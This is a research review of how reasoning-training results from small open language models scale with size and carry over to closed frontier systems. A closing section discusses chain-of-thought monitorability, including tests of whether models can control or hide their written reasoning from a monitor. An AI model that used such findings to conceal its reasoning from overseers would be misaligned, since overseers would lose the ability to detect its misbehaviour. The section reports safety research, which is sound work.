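At the shared rate, the gain rose steadily with size, and the 2.3B model seemed unable to learn the task. At the higher rate, the 2.3B model did learn it, and the 4.5B model gained the most. The higher rate was clearly better for the two smaller models, even with about half as many steps. For the two larger models, the difference between the rates was too small to detect.

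Compute and architecture also varied with size. Because every model took the same number of steps at the shared rate, the 31B run used 6 to 13 times as much compute as the 2.3B run. The two smaller models also differ in design from the two larger ones, and about half of the rise in gains at the shared rate occurs between 4.5B and 12B, where the design changes. Tabacof and Joglekar therefore didn't fit a scaling curve.

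If one algorithm needs a higher learning rate than another on small models but not on large ones, using the same rate for both will make their ranking appear to change with size. Tuning each algorithm at each size would avoid this, but it would multiply the number of runs.

The setting with the highest score isn't always the best one. The 2.3B seller gained 0.050 at ten times the shared rate, more than at triple that rate. But most of the gain came against a buyer from the same model family as the training buyers, and 91.6% of the seller's turns had fragments of computer-readable code in the text.

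### Ranking pretraining data with small models

Developers also use small models to choose pretraining data, and the evidence for this practice is more encouraging. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. They checked how often two datasets ranked in the same order at a smaller size as at 1B, based on average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

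Ranking datasets using models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset at 1B in about 80% of pairs, equivalent to a tau of about 0.6. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and a 150M run used about 2% as much compute as a 1B run. Fitting curves across several sizes did no better for the same compute, though in principle such curves could predict when one dataset will overtake another, which a ranking at one size can't.

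Mathematics was an exception. On two mathematics tests, the accuracy of choices based on the small models was close to chance. Programming tests were equally unpredictable until Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability that the small models assigned to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. About 80% of the choices were then correct. For mathematics, this worked only if they also judged the 1B models by probability.

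The probability that a model produces a correct solution can show progress that accuracy misses. Suppose better data raises that probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The model's accuracy on a short test will almost certainly be zero both times, but its loss on that solution, $-\ln p$, falls from 9.2 to 6.9.

Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, saw the same problem during the pretraining of a 1B model. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fluctuated and drifted downwards, even though larger models trained on the same data improved steadily. Their method, rBridge, uses a worked solution from a much stronger model and measures how well the small model predicts it. For each token $i$ of the solution, the score is

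$$-\log p_{\text{small}}(i) \times w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is larger when the stronger model was more confident in that token. This gives more weight to the essential steps of the reasoning than to incidental choices of wording or layout.

rBridge used models with fewer than 100 million parameters to predict how the 25 *DataDecide* datasets would rank for a 1.2B model, and it ordered up to 80.8% of pairs correctly. It needed at least 100 times less compute than the best alternative to reach the same accuracy. But Koh and colleagues tested this on science and common-sense questions, because MATH-500 was too noisy even at 1.2B.

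For mathematics, Koh and colleagues followed a 1B model and a 13B model through pretraining on the same data. The 1B model's rBridge score explained 89% of the variation in the 13B model's MATH-500 accuracy, while the 1B model's own accuracy explained 13%. The score is therefore useful for forecasting what more training will achieve. The result is weaker evidence that rBridge can identify the better of two datasets, because both models improve as training goes on. Koh and colleagues tested this at 7B with only two datasets, and rBridge correctly identified the better one on all five tests, including MATH-500.

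### Why data may be easier to rank than algorithms

Whether a small experiment finds the right winner depends on the gap between the options and the noise in their scores. If two options truly differ by $\delta$ at the size tested, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of ranking them correctly is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

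where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With noise of 2 points, a 5-point gap comes out in the right order 96% of the time, but a 1-point gap only 64% of the time. Magnusson and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, with better predictions on tests where scores varied little between runs or differed widely between datasets.

Reinforcement-learning studies often compare close variants of one algorithm on tests with few questions, so the differences between methods are small and the scores are noisy. Preference training has the same difficulty. Li compared DPO with 19 alternatives at 1.5B, training each five times, and found none significantly better than DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. A ranking of such similar methods could change if the experiment were repeated at the same size. A smooth loss is less noisy because every token contributes to it.

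The training material also differs. Models of every size read the same text in a pretraining comparison, but in reinforcement learning each model learns from its own answers, so a stronger model gives the algorithm different material to work with. This can change the true ranking of the algorithms, even when performance is measured precisely. The ranking may also depend on when training stops, since Khatri and colleagues found that methods ahead early in a run can be overtaken later.

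Rankings of datasets also have weaknesses. *DataDecide* covers models only up to 1B parameters, far smaller than most models in reasoning research. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that slightly raising the learning rate for GPT-2 Small reversed the ranking of two versions of a web dataset.

A simplified calculation for a single training step shows how the better dataset can depend on the learning rate. The step reduces the loss by roughly $a\eta - b\eta^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $a$ measures how useful the data is and $b$ measures how much is lost by moving too far at once. Suppose one dataset has $a = 1$ and $b = 4$, and another has $a = 0.8$ and $b = 2$. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first reduces the loss by 0.040 and the second by 0.035, but at 0.15 the reductions are 0.060 and 0.075. Before choosing a dataset for a large model, a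 developer should therefore check that it is also better on the small model at other reasonable learning rates.

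## Which effects of reasoning training change with model size?

Larger models usually score higher after reasoning training, but some effects that researchers first attributed to size depend more on pretraining. After reinforcement learning, a 7B model with suitable pretraining has outscored a 32B model. In models up to 32B, ordinary reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability on problems the models could already solve, and there is little sign that this changes with size.

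### Reinforcement learning against distillation

DeepSeek's researchers wanted to know whether a smaller model could learn to reason as well through its own reinforcement learning as by imitating R1. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. Then they compared it with a 32B Qwen model that they had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples generated with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent:

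| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Even DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, beat the 32B model trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that small models need enormous computing power to learn through reinforcement learning and may still do worse than distilled ones.

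The revised version of the paper also reports that DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on a 7B dense model and a 16B mixture-of-experts model, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models tended to repeat themselves instead of making use of the extra reasoning. Models of 32B, 230B and 671B improved substantially. The researchers therefore recommend using a sufficiently large model to test reinforcement learning from scratch.

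Another experiment in the same paper makes size a less convincing explanation. The researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its pretraining data couldn't have included such a model's reasoning. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Parameter count can't explain why one 7B model failed and another improved. Qwen2-Math-7B's mathematical pretraining is a likely reason, though the runs may have differed in other ways.

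### MiMo-7B

The phone maker Xiaomi designed a 7B model for reasoning from the start. *MiMo* (2025) describes pretraining on about 25 trillion tokens. In the second of three stages, mathematics and code made up around 70% of the data. The last stage added about 10% synthetic answers to mathematics, coding and writing questions. Xiaomi then tried reinforcement learning directly on the base model, supervised fine-tuning on about 500,000 examples, and a combination of the two. The AIME scores, in percent, were:

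| Version | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 32.9 | 24.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.4 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | 58.7 | 44.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 68.2 | 55.4 |

With reinforcement learning alone, MiMo-7B scored 9 points higher than DeepSeek's 32B model on AIME 2024. It also scored higher than DAPO-Qwen-32B, which got about 50%.

Pretraining explains most of the difference between MiMo and the other 7B models. Before any reinforcement learning, MiMo's base model scored higher on AIME 2024 than Qwen2-Math-7B did after 10,000 updates. Training length explains less, since DeepSeek's 32B run also lasted more than 10,000 steps and still ended behind MiMo.

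However, MiMo doesn't show that a small model can do without a teacher, because Xiaomi used reasoning models to generate its synthetic pretraining data. The base model had therefore already learned from stronger models' answers. DeepSeek had chosen Qwen2-Math-7B to avoid this. The comparison between reinforcement learning and distillation is less clear when the base model has already been through something like distillation.

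For MiMo, the two methods worked about equally well, and using both worked better than using either alone. Xiaomi later increased the fine-tuning data to 6 million examples, which raised the AIME 2024 score from 58.7% to 68.3%. For a newer version, Xiaomi raised the answer limit during reinforcement learning from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens. This version scored 80.1%, about the same as R1's 79.8%, although Xiaomi also allowed it longer answers in the test.

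Other developers' results also suggest that DeepSeek's ranking isn't a general rule for small models. *Magistral* (2025), from Mistral, reports that a 24B model trained only by reinforcement learning did about as well on AIME 2024 as a distilled version. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to 7B models that had already been distilled, which improved them significantly and closed much of the gap between the weaker and stronger starting models.

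Below 1B parameters, the evidence favours supervised fine-tuning over reinforcement learning. In *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a 950M base model scored 57.0% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning and 74.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Further reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model brought no significant improvement. But these reinforcement learning runs lasted only 100 steps, with 32 questions per step and 8 answers per question. That makes 25,600 answers, compared with about 5.3 million in R1-Zero's training, so a longer run might improve the small model more.

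### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

*DeepSeekMath* found no gain in pass@k from reinforcement learning on a 7B model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) later tested this much more widely in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base and trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 at 7B, 14B and 32B, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem. They also tested programming and questions about images.

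The pattern was similar at every size. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a test of mathematics and science problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead after 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

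Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Each AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would find the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of the problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME, where guessing matters more, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The programming results are more convincing, because a program that passes every test case is very unlikely to be a guess.

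A weak prompt for the base model matters less here than in comparisons of single answers. Yue and colleagues measured the base Qwen2.5-7B at 34.5% on MATH-500, compared with 64.6% in *A Sober Look*. A better prompt would have reduced the trained model's lead on one attempt, but it probably wouldn't have hurt the base model's coverage, so the main conclusion would still hold.

In another experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and followed its coverage over time. The scores are in percent:

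| Training step | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss in coverage came later. With 128 problems per step, the model had gone through its training set almost 29 times by step 450. This repetition may have contributed to the loss in coverage, and a larger training set might have preserved more of it. But coverage also fell on the training problems themselves, from 67.2% to 64.3%, so poor generalization can't be the whole explanation.

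Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit what current RLVR can achieve. They found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked this on only two AIME problems. In contrast, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating a stronger model, had well above the coverage of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Imitating a stronger model can therefore add solutions that a small base model rarely or never finds.

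*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same thing with easier problems. Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B corrected 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token. With 64 random samples per problem, the base model solved all 29. Its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5%, so most of these were problems it already often got right.

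### How a model loses solutions

*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss to "negative interference". Training the model to solve one problem changes parameters it also uses for other problems, which can make it less likely to solve those. Easy problems have the most influence because they supply most of the correct answers in training. Once the model rarely solves a hard problem, GRPO has few correct answers to relearn it from.

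*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) gives an example that fits this account. One problem asked for a guarantee based on Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its average. The base model gave the exact bound once in 256 attempts and more often used an approximation based on the normal distribution. Supervised fine-tuning on verified solutions raised that to 39 in 256. Four models trained with GRPO never found the exact bound, and more than 80% of their answers used the approximation. GRPO couldn't have strengthened the preference for the approximation using groups in which every answer was wrong, so the change probably came from training on other problems.

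If that is the cause, different training data should help. Nguyen and colleagues tested SELF, a method that trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong. It also replaces GRPO's usual drift penalty with one that discourages the model from forgetting its original answers. SELF raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's coverage above the base model's on all four tests, by 1.8 to 7.8 points, and kept its single-attempt accuracy close to GRPO's. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve a 7B model without reducing its coverage, even if plain GRPO does reduce it.

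### Do larger models lose more?

Nguyen and colleagues also write that coverage tends to shrink more in larger models, but their own results are mixed. These are the changes in coverage after GRPO, in percentage points, with 1,024 attempts per problem on AIME and 256 on the other tests:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −8.1 | +2.9 | −4.5 |
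| AIME 2025 | −3.8 | −9.0 | −22.9 |
| MATH-500 | −0.6 | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| Minerva | −5.6 | −6.3 | +1.5 |
| Average | −4.5 | −3.9 | −7.3 |

The 7B model lost more coverage than the 1.5B model on three of the four tests, but it gained on AIME 2024, so its average loss was slightly smaller. A change of 9 points on AIME amounts to fewer than three problems. The table doesn't show a clear effect of size.

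Llama's large loss of coverage on AIME 2025 is also hard to interpret. Before training, the model was right in only 0.32% of attempts, yet it got 48% of the problems right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Random guessing would be right in 0.1% of attempts and get 64% of the problems right at least once. Much of Llama's coverage may therefore have come from luck, and training could have lowered it just by making the guesses less varied.

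*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compares two larger Qwen2.5 models before and after training with the SimpleRL recipe, using average scores over six tests. At 7B, pass@1 rose from 37.9% to 51.0%, while pass@64 rose from 75.4% to 76.0%. At 14B, pass@1 rose from 37.7% to 54.6%, while pass@64 stayed at 77.4%. Training also reduced the variety of the models' first calculations, with entropy falling by 30% at 7B and 41% at 14B. Despite the larger drop in entropy, the 14B model solved as many problems in 64 attempts as it had before training.

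Comparisons with very small base models can mislead because these models may not finish their answers. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78.4% of its answers within 8,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 32,000 barely helped. For the base models from 7B to 32B, at most 2% of answers were cut off. Training a 1.5B model may therefore improve its coverage by teaching it to stop, which the larger models could already do.

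### Longer training and larger models

The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that most reinforcement-learning runs are too short. *BroRL* (2025) cites ProRL as evidence that prolonged training can expand what a model can solve. *BroRL* samples more answers per problem, which makes rare solutions more likely to turn up in training. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of 8 answers will include a correct one, compared with 28% of groups of 32. Yue and colleagues had found that groups of 32 improved coverage a little, but the base model still ended up with higher coverage.

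ProRL's models face a harder test in Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a set of 181 mathematics problems that small open models often fail to solve in 1,024 attempts. The researchers confirmed the answers with stronger models. They then counted how many problems each trained model could solve, out of those that its starting model had never solved:

| Starting model | Further training | Newly solved problems |
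|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 6 of 115 (5%) |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | ProRL, first version | 9 of 115 (8%) |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | ProRL, second version | 11 of 115 (10%) |
| R1-Distill-7B | Skywork-OR1 | 21 of 99 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B base | Distillation | 66 of 112 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B base | Distillation | 77 of 116 (66%) |

Longer training helped, but the two ProRL versions differed by only two problems. Some of the smaller gains may be luck. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in another 1,024. The problem could therefore count as "newly solved" without any training. The 5% to 10% gains are thus weak evidence of new abilities, but the gains from distillation are much too large to be explained by luck.

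The 7B model trained with reinforcement learning did better than the 1.5B ones, but size may not be the reason. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out that Skywork's training controlled entropy and sampled at a higher temperature, both of which encourage exploration. The starting models had also failed on different sets of problems.

Researchers disagree about when new abilities would appear during training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training concentrates on familiar answers and may narrow coverage, while prolonged training explores more and widens it. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the opposite order. They trained models of 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters directly from their base versions, and saw a phase of discovery followed by a long phase of refining what the models had found. In Yue and colleagues' run, MATH-500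 coverage rose and later fell, which fits the second account better, but the rise was only five problems.

*Ring-Zero* is the clearest test of reinforcement learning well above 32B. The 1-trillion-parameter model needed fewer samples to improve than the 104B one and reached a much higher level. Larger models can therefore gain more from this training, as the curves fitted to Qwen2.5 also suggest. It is less certain whether they also gain more new abilities, because the detailed comparisons of coverage by Yue, Nguyen and their colleagues include no models above 32B. Even in that range, Cheng and colleagues saw a single 14B model's coverage rise on some tests and fall on others.

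### Is there a threshold at about 7B?

Any size threshold for learning to reason through reinforcement learning must depend on more than the number of parameters. DeepSeek's attempts failed at 7B and 16B, but Qwen2-Math-7B and MiMo-7B both improved a great deal. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model also scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, so even a model that small can use long reasoning once it has learned how from examples.

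An apparent threshold can also come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability $s$, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability $s^{20}$:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of a correct final answer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |

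When a test counts only final answers, steady improvement on the individual steps looks like a sudden new ability. A smoother measure can reveal the earlier improvement, as rBridge did for a 1B model whose MATH-500 accuracy showed almost no improvement. The jump still matters to someone who needs a correct answer, but it doesn't mean the larger model reasons in a fundamentally different way.

In reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing scoring also weakens the training signal. *MiMo* gives AIME 2024 scores for three base models of about the same size. Treating each score as the chance of solving every problem shows roughly how often a group of 16 answers would include a correct one:

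| Base model | Score on AIME 2024 | Groups with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 82% |
| MiMo-7B | 32.9% | 99.8% |

The real shares would be lower, especially for the two stronger models, because the problems vary in difficulty. Still, training on problems of this difficulty would give Llama very little to learn from. This threshold is real, but it depends on how hard the problems are for the model, and easier problems or partial credit can lower it. Xiaomi used partial credit for this purpose when training MiMo on code, giving a program points for passing some of the test cases instead of requiring it to pass them all.

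Partial credit wouldn't solve every problem DeepSeek saw. Its small models also started repeating themselves in long answers, which is a fault in their writing rather than in the test's scoring. Training on examples of long reasoning, in pretraining or fine-tuning, seems to be the more direct remedy.

### Seven billion parameters in different years

If pretraining matters this much, "a 7B model" is too vague a description to predict how training will go. AIME scores for models of 7B and 8B changed enormously in less than a year:

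| Model | Release | AIME 2024, % | AIME 2025, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | July 2024 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | August 2024 | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | September 2024 | 10.1 | 4.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | January 2025 | 55.5 | 38.8 |
| MiMo-7B, latest version | 2025 | 80.1 | 70.2 |

Reasoning training accounts for much, but not all, of the rise. MiMo's base model scored 24.3% on AIME 2025, more than five times the score of the Qwen2.5-7B base model. GPT-4o, a leading closed model in 2024, scored 9.3% on AIME 2024, so small models had far surpassed it on AIME by 2025.

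In May 2026, the two most downloaded models of this size still dated from 2024. A 2026 paper may therefore use one of these or a much newer model, and readers can't tell which from the parameter count alone. A low ceiling measured on a 2024 model may be weak evidence about a newer model of the same size.

Standard benchmarks don't always identify the better starting point either. MiMo's base model scored 37.4% on MATH and 75.2% on GSM8K, below Qwen2.5-7B's 44.3% and 80.2%. A researcher choosing by those two tests would have picked Qwen2.5-7B, although MiMo was three times as accurate on AIME 2024.

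## Do results from small open models carry over to closed frontier systems?

Outsiders can send the same prompts to Qwen2.5-7B and to a closed frontier system, but they can't put both through the same training. So they can't directly test most claims about how reasoning training works in closed systems. Researchers usually argue instead that the models are similar enough for results to carry over, but this argument is convincing for only a few kinds of result. The comparisons outsiders can make also show that closed model families differ from one another.

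### The argument from shared architecture

The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Closed frontier systems are transformers, the standard neural-network design for language models. They learn to predict text and then go through reinforcement learning.
2. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are also transformers, and researchers can train them in the same way.
3. Models with the same architecture and training methods respond to an experiment in the same way.
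4. Results from the small models therefore hold for closed systems.

There is good evidence that the training methods for open and closed reasoning models are broadly similar. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, traces the company's reasoning models to a 2023 project called RLSlow. Its early results convinced researchers that they could scale up training that lets pretrained models form their own chains of thought (written reasoning). R1-Zero's training was much the same at that level of detail.

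Similar architecture is weak evidence that results from small open models will carry over to closed frontier systems. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 have similar architectures, yet training with random rewards greatly improved some Qwen models and didn't help Llama.

A result from a small open model should carry over to a closed frontier system if its cause is something both models share. For example, GRPO's formula means that a model of any size learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. Qwen's response to random rewards may not carry over, because it depends at least partly on Qwen's pretraining, which a closed system may not share. Researchers therefore need to know why a result occurred before generalizing it, and they often disagree about the cause.

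Agreement between several open model families is helpful evidence, but its cause may be absent from closed systems. For example, in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 705 failures that people reported when running or fine-tuning DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. They chose these families for their popularity and because they came from three different companies. The root causes were similar in all three, so the researchers attributed them to the shared software ecosystem. But the largest group of causes, 45.7%, was faults in the user's computing environment, such as conflicting software. Customers of a closed system don't face those faults because they don't run the model themselves. Similarly, open families might agree in a reasoning experiment because they learned from similar public data.

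### Is the architecture still the same?

Outsiders can't easily confirm that the newest closed systems have the same architecture as Qwen and Llama. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the news site The Information reported that the model was a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of the same layers several times. Looping lets a model do more computation before it writes a token, without adding parameters. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses the design as a rumour.

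Pachocki responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site that published a translation of Raschka's article. That doesn't settle whether Astra loops. If it does, an open-weight looped model such as Nanbeige4.2-3B might be a better stand-in for it than Qwen2.5-7B for some questions, but outsiders don't know enough about Astra to choose between them.

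Training is also likely to differ more between companies as they use reinforcement learning for more than mathematics. Developers now build simulated settings, called environments, in which a model practises tasks such as using a website. The newsletter Big Technology expects models to diverge as each company decides which activities to emphasise. Two models trained with the same algorithm could therefore learn very different things.

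### What outsiders don't know

The lack of information about closed systems affects almost every comparison with small models. These are the main gaps, most of which Michaelov and colleagues discuss:

| What outsiders don't know | What they can't safely infer |
|---|---|
| Training data | Whether a high score reflects ability or leaked test questions |
| Number of parameters | Whether size explains a difference from a 7B model |
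| Training stages | Whether pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning caused a behaviour |
| Hidden prompts, tools and filters | Whether the behaviour comes from the language model or from something around it |
| Silent updates | Whether two scores describe the same system, or whether a result still holds |
| Output probabilities and internal activity | How likely the model considered other answers, and how it reached its own |

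Silent updates can have large effects. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether numbers are prime, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Scores on a yes-or-no test can shift this much if a model merely starts to prefer the other answer, so the models' mathematical ability may not have changed much. OpenAI has since withdrawn those versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

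Hidden components cause what Michaelov and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. A closed system may include a calculator, web search, several language models or a filter that changes the answer. If the system beats Qwen2.5-7B at arithmetic, the calculator might be the reason. Developers also rarely disclose exactly how the system samples its tokens, and the sampling method can change the answers.

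Some experiments can't be run on a model that returns only text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater instead. A researcher may want to know whether a model assigns a higher probability to "leaves", which would work, than to "water", which wouldn't. Closed systems generally don't provide probabilities for words the researcher chooses. Asking the model which word is better is a different test, because the result also depends on how well the model answers questions.

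Developers of closed systems also usually offer only the finished model, not the base model. Researchers could estimate such a system's coverage on AIME by sampling 1,024 answers to each of 30 problems. But to find out whether reinforcement learning had raised or lowered its coverage, they would also need to test the model as it was before that training.

### When closed systems are the wrong choice

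Closed systems are good evidence that something is possible. If one writes a proof and a computer verifies it, the proof is valid no matter how the system produced it. Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed systems for this purpose and for studying how people interact with widely used products or what harms those products cause.

For most other scientific questions, they recommend open-weight models. They think closed systems could in principle be used to measure or compare performance if developers fixed the problems above, but not to study internal mechanisms. They also argue that a higher reported score isn't enough reason to choose a closed system. The CSET study by Miller and colleagues found a similar divide in practice. Of the eight ways researchers used models, five required the weights, two mostly did, and one, prompting, did not.

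This is a strong argument against the view that closed systems are better research material because they are more capable. But reproducible results don't make an open-weight model representative. A precise, repeatable measurement of Qwen2.5-7B could still be a poor predictor of how Astra behaves. Someone who wants to know that has to test Astra, even if the test is less reliable.

### The gap in reinforcement-learning compute

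A small-model experiment also involves much less training than a frontier system receives. These are the publicly known amounts for four runs:

| Reinforcement-learning run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pang and Wang, 7B | under 200 |
| *Tulu 3*, 8B | 520 |
| Khatri and colleagues, longest 8B run | 100,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 671B | 100,000 |

R1-Zero's training used at least 500 times as many GPU-hours as Pang and Wang's, but R1-Zero uses about five times as many parameters for each token. If the GPUs were equally productive, R1-Zero's training therefore processed about 100 times as many tokens. That is still far beyond the roughly two to three times the compute over which researchers have successfully extended language-model training curves.

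The gap is avoidable with small models. Khatri and colleagues trained an 8B model for as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero used, and on newer GPUs. But most of the team worked at Meta, and few university groups could afford to do the same.

R1-Zero is also an outdated measure of frontier training. Its reinforcement learning used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. If a closed system used ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute as R1-Zero, it would have used at least 5,000 times as much as Pang and Wang's run.

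Figures for 2026 show that spending is growing, but they don't give the compute used for any one model's reinforcement learning. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that increases in reinforcement-learning compute were producing major gains in capability. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, updated in November, estimates that Anthropic's total compute spending is growing fourfold each year. The research group also estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including the compute used to serve customers.

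The training tasks are expensive too. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning would cost $200,000 and Pang and Wang's less than $400. Even with enough GPUs, a university group would still lack most of the tasks that frontier systems are trained on.

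### The same tests on small and frontier models

Tests that require only prompts can be run on both small open models and closed frontier systems. Several recent comparisons examine whether a model's written reasoning reliably shows how it works. If it does, people can monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

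In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether models can control how they write their reasoning when told to, for example by avoiding a certain word. A model that can't do this will probably struggle to hide its reasoning from a monitor. Frontier models did surprisingly badly on the test. In two open-weight families, larger models had somewhat more control, but the effect levelled off at larger sizes. Control fell quickly with more post-training and longer reasoning.

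Control was therefore limited in both the open and closed models, and size alone would have been a poor predictor of how much control a model had. Control rose from small base models to larger ones, but frontier systems also get far more post-training, which reduced control in these tests.

Closed model families also differ from each other. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts, reports that Google's Gemini models, including some of the weaker ones, generally have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the most control of any current model, which nobody had noticed because the test for it didn't exist when Google released the model. Results from an open model that behaved exactly like OpenAI's could therefore still fail to carry over to Google's.

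*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post by draganover (2026), presents evidence that base models can do more without writing any reasoning as they get better at predicting text. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, the analysis included 25 open-weight models, which suggests the trend isn't unique to one company.

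Barlark reports that Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above a line fitted to earlier models on one benchmark, and that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 8 above on another. OpenAI had included Astra when fitting its own line, which made the model look ordinary. The exact figures depend on how closely a fairly small set of models happened to follow the line, but the gap is a reason for caution about extending the line to models with a new design.

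The test is also harder to run on closed systems because users can't always turn off the model's reasoning. The analysis excluded any of Anthropic's Claude models that reasoned in more than 10% of samples. For the remaining Claude models, it counted samples with reasoning as wrong. If a model would have answered 60% correctly without reasoning but reasoned aloud in 10% of samples, its score would be 54%. So the scores of open and closed models aren't quite comparable, even on the same questions.

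### Does written reasoning show what the model computed?

A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before writing each token. If a problem needs more, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them in later steps. Its written reasoning is then part of the computation, although it may still leave things out. But a stronger model might solve the same problem before writing anything, and its written reasoning could then be incomplete or invented afterwards.

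Small models probably need to write out steps that larger ones can do internally, so their text may be a better record of how they solve a problem. Pang and Wang measured changes in strategy by reading Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers. Researchers using the same procedure on a frontier system might conclude that the model had stopped deriving solutions step by step when it had only stopped writing the steps down.

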